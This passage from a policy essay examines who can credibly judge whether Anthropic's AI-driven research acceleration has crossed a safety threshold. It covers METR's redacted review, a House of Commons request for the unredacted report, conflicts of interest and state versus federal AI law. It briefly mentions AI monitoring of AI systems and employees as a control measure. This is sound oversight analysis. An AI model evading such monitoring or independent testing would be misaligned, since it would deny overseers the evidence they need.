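Anthropic's interests are also harder to identify than a transplant surgeon's. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. A company selling that much stock might want to avoid a finding that brings new safety duties and alarming headlines, but it might also want investors to know that its research is speeding up. Securities law also penalizes companies that leave important risks out of a prospectus, so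 the lawyers may have influenced the disclosure as much as the safety staff did. The record doesn't show which of these motives mattered most.

Anthropic did not reach the convenient conclusion that it was below the line, but the consequences of crossing it are fairly mild. The company plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems, and publish further risk reports. The policy makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

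### What METR could see

Anthropic had also let outsiders examine the question. The nonprofit METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, studied internal data, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

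METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration but called that figure very uncertain.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report the further caveat that the speedup might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and might not extend to messier work. But METR was confident that growth in training computation had not caused the speedup.

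A threshold of exactly 2 falls well within this uncertainty. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. When a patient's carbon dioxide falls just short of the target in an apnea test, doctors can wait a few minutes and measure again, but METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide for a difference of 0.03 to matter.

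METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

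METR has criticized the company before. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the report's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions.

METR's independence has limits, however. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by describing its redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material.

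That reason deserves some weight. Publishing the details of how a company speeds up its research might worsen the danger the threshold is meant to address, whereas a family's lawyer can show a patient's brain scan to any neurologist without endangering anyone else. But readers have to take METR's word for the most important evidence, and METR had access only because Anthropic invited it. A hospital would not be allowed to choose its own second doctor, decide which findings she could report, and leave her out the next time.

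### Who else could judge

In September, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed questions for the companies in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). One was whether the companies should be allowed to decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to require independent safety testing.

On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the missing information. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

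Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, and asked instead for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. His request seems hard to refuse for the reason Anthropic gave, since the report would not help competitors if the committee kept it confidential. Anthropic might still worry about leaks, or about setting a precedent for requests from other parliaments.

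The possible judges of an AI system differ in ways that the rule about transplant surgeons doesn't cover, including how much access they have to the system. Hospitals already give a second doctor access to the patient, so the rule didn't need to address access.

| Judge | Stake in the answer | Access to evidence | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor declaring brain death | None in the transplant | Examines the patient | Yes |
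| AI company | Develops and sells the model | Full | Under its own policy |
| METR | Unpaid, but relies on invitations | Extensive, with limits on what it can publish | No |
| European Commission | No share in the profits | Can demand it | Yes |
| House of Commons committee | No share in the profits | Refused as of December 4 | No |

Anthropic also has an internal body that is meant to be disinterested, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its board. They could replace directors who ignored a dangerous test result, but the Trust is not a testing organization and would depend on someone else to produce that result. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft planned for verifying AGI would have been more independent, but the companies announced no definition for it to apply.

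Chan and Huamani report that the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI have supported the idea of giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. That would solve part of the problem, but it would not settle who picks the evaluators or who can publish what they find. The pretraining limits that Pachocki proposed and Kaplan discussed would also be commitments that each company adopts for itself.

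A government body needs people who understand frontier models, and AI companies are eager to hire the same people. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Parliament that officials learned of the plan on July 31 and agreed in August that Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The company announced the job on September 2, and four days later he decided to resign as chair, though he was to stay until November 6 under further restrictions.

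Nothing in the letter suggests that Clifford misused his position, but the case shows how much harder it is to separate roles when the field is small. A hospital can find a neurologist who has never met the transplant team, but a regulator that needs someone who understands how a frontier company trains its models will mostly find people who have worked at one or may want to work at one. Waiting periods between jobs would help, as would paying public evaluators enough that they don't need to leave.

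### One line or fifty

McMath could be legally alive in New Jersey and legally dead in California without putting anyone else in danger. New Jersey's exemption is also cautious, since it delays a declaration of death. Suppose a state instead let surgeons take organs from patients in a vegetative state. Few people would defend that as acceptable variation between states, and families would be afraid to let an ambulance take a relative there.

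An AI law stricter than those of neighboring states is more like New Jersey's exemption, and a more lenient one is more like the imaginary state. If New York requires an extra report, the developer pays for it and people elsewhere may benefit. If another state requires nothing and a company there releases a model that helps someone make a virus, the virus can spread to other states.

This suggests that Congress should set a minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. Several recent federal efforts would instead restrict state laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The bipartisan House draft of 2026 would also override state laws.

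Supporters of a single federal rule have a fair point about cost. Fifty definitions of a frontier model would be a nuisance for large companies and could put small ones out of business, and companies might spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on testing. The UDDA's drafters wanted uniformity for similar reasons. But they offered the states a standard to adopt, whereas a moratorium would remove the states' rules without necessarily replacing them, which would make the argument for uniformity much weaker.

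States can also regulate some developers based elsewhere. New York's law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate there, so a developer in a lenient state still has to comply if it wants customers in New York. This works less well for a model that a company never sells. The threshold that Anthropic says it has met concerns the use of AI inside a company to build more AI, and a company avoiding state rules could do that work wherever the law was weakest.
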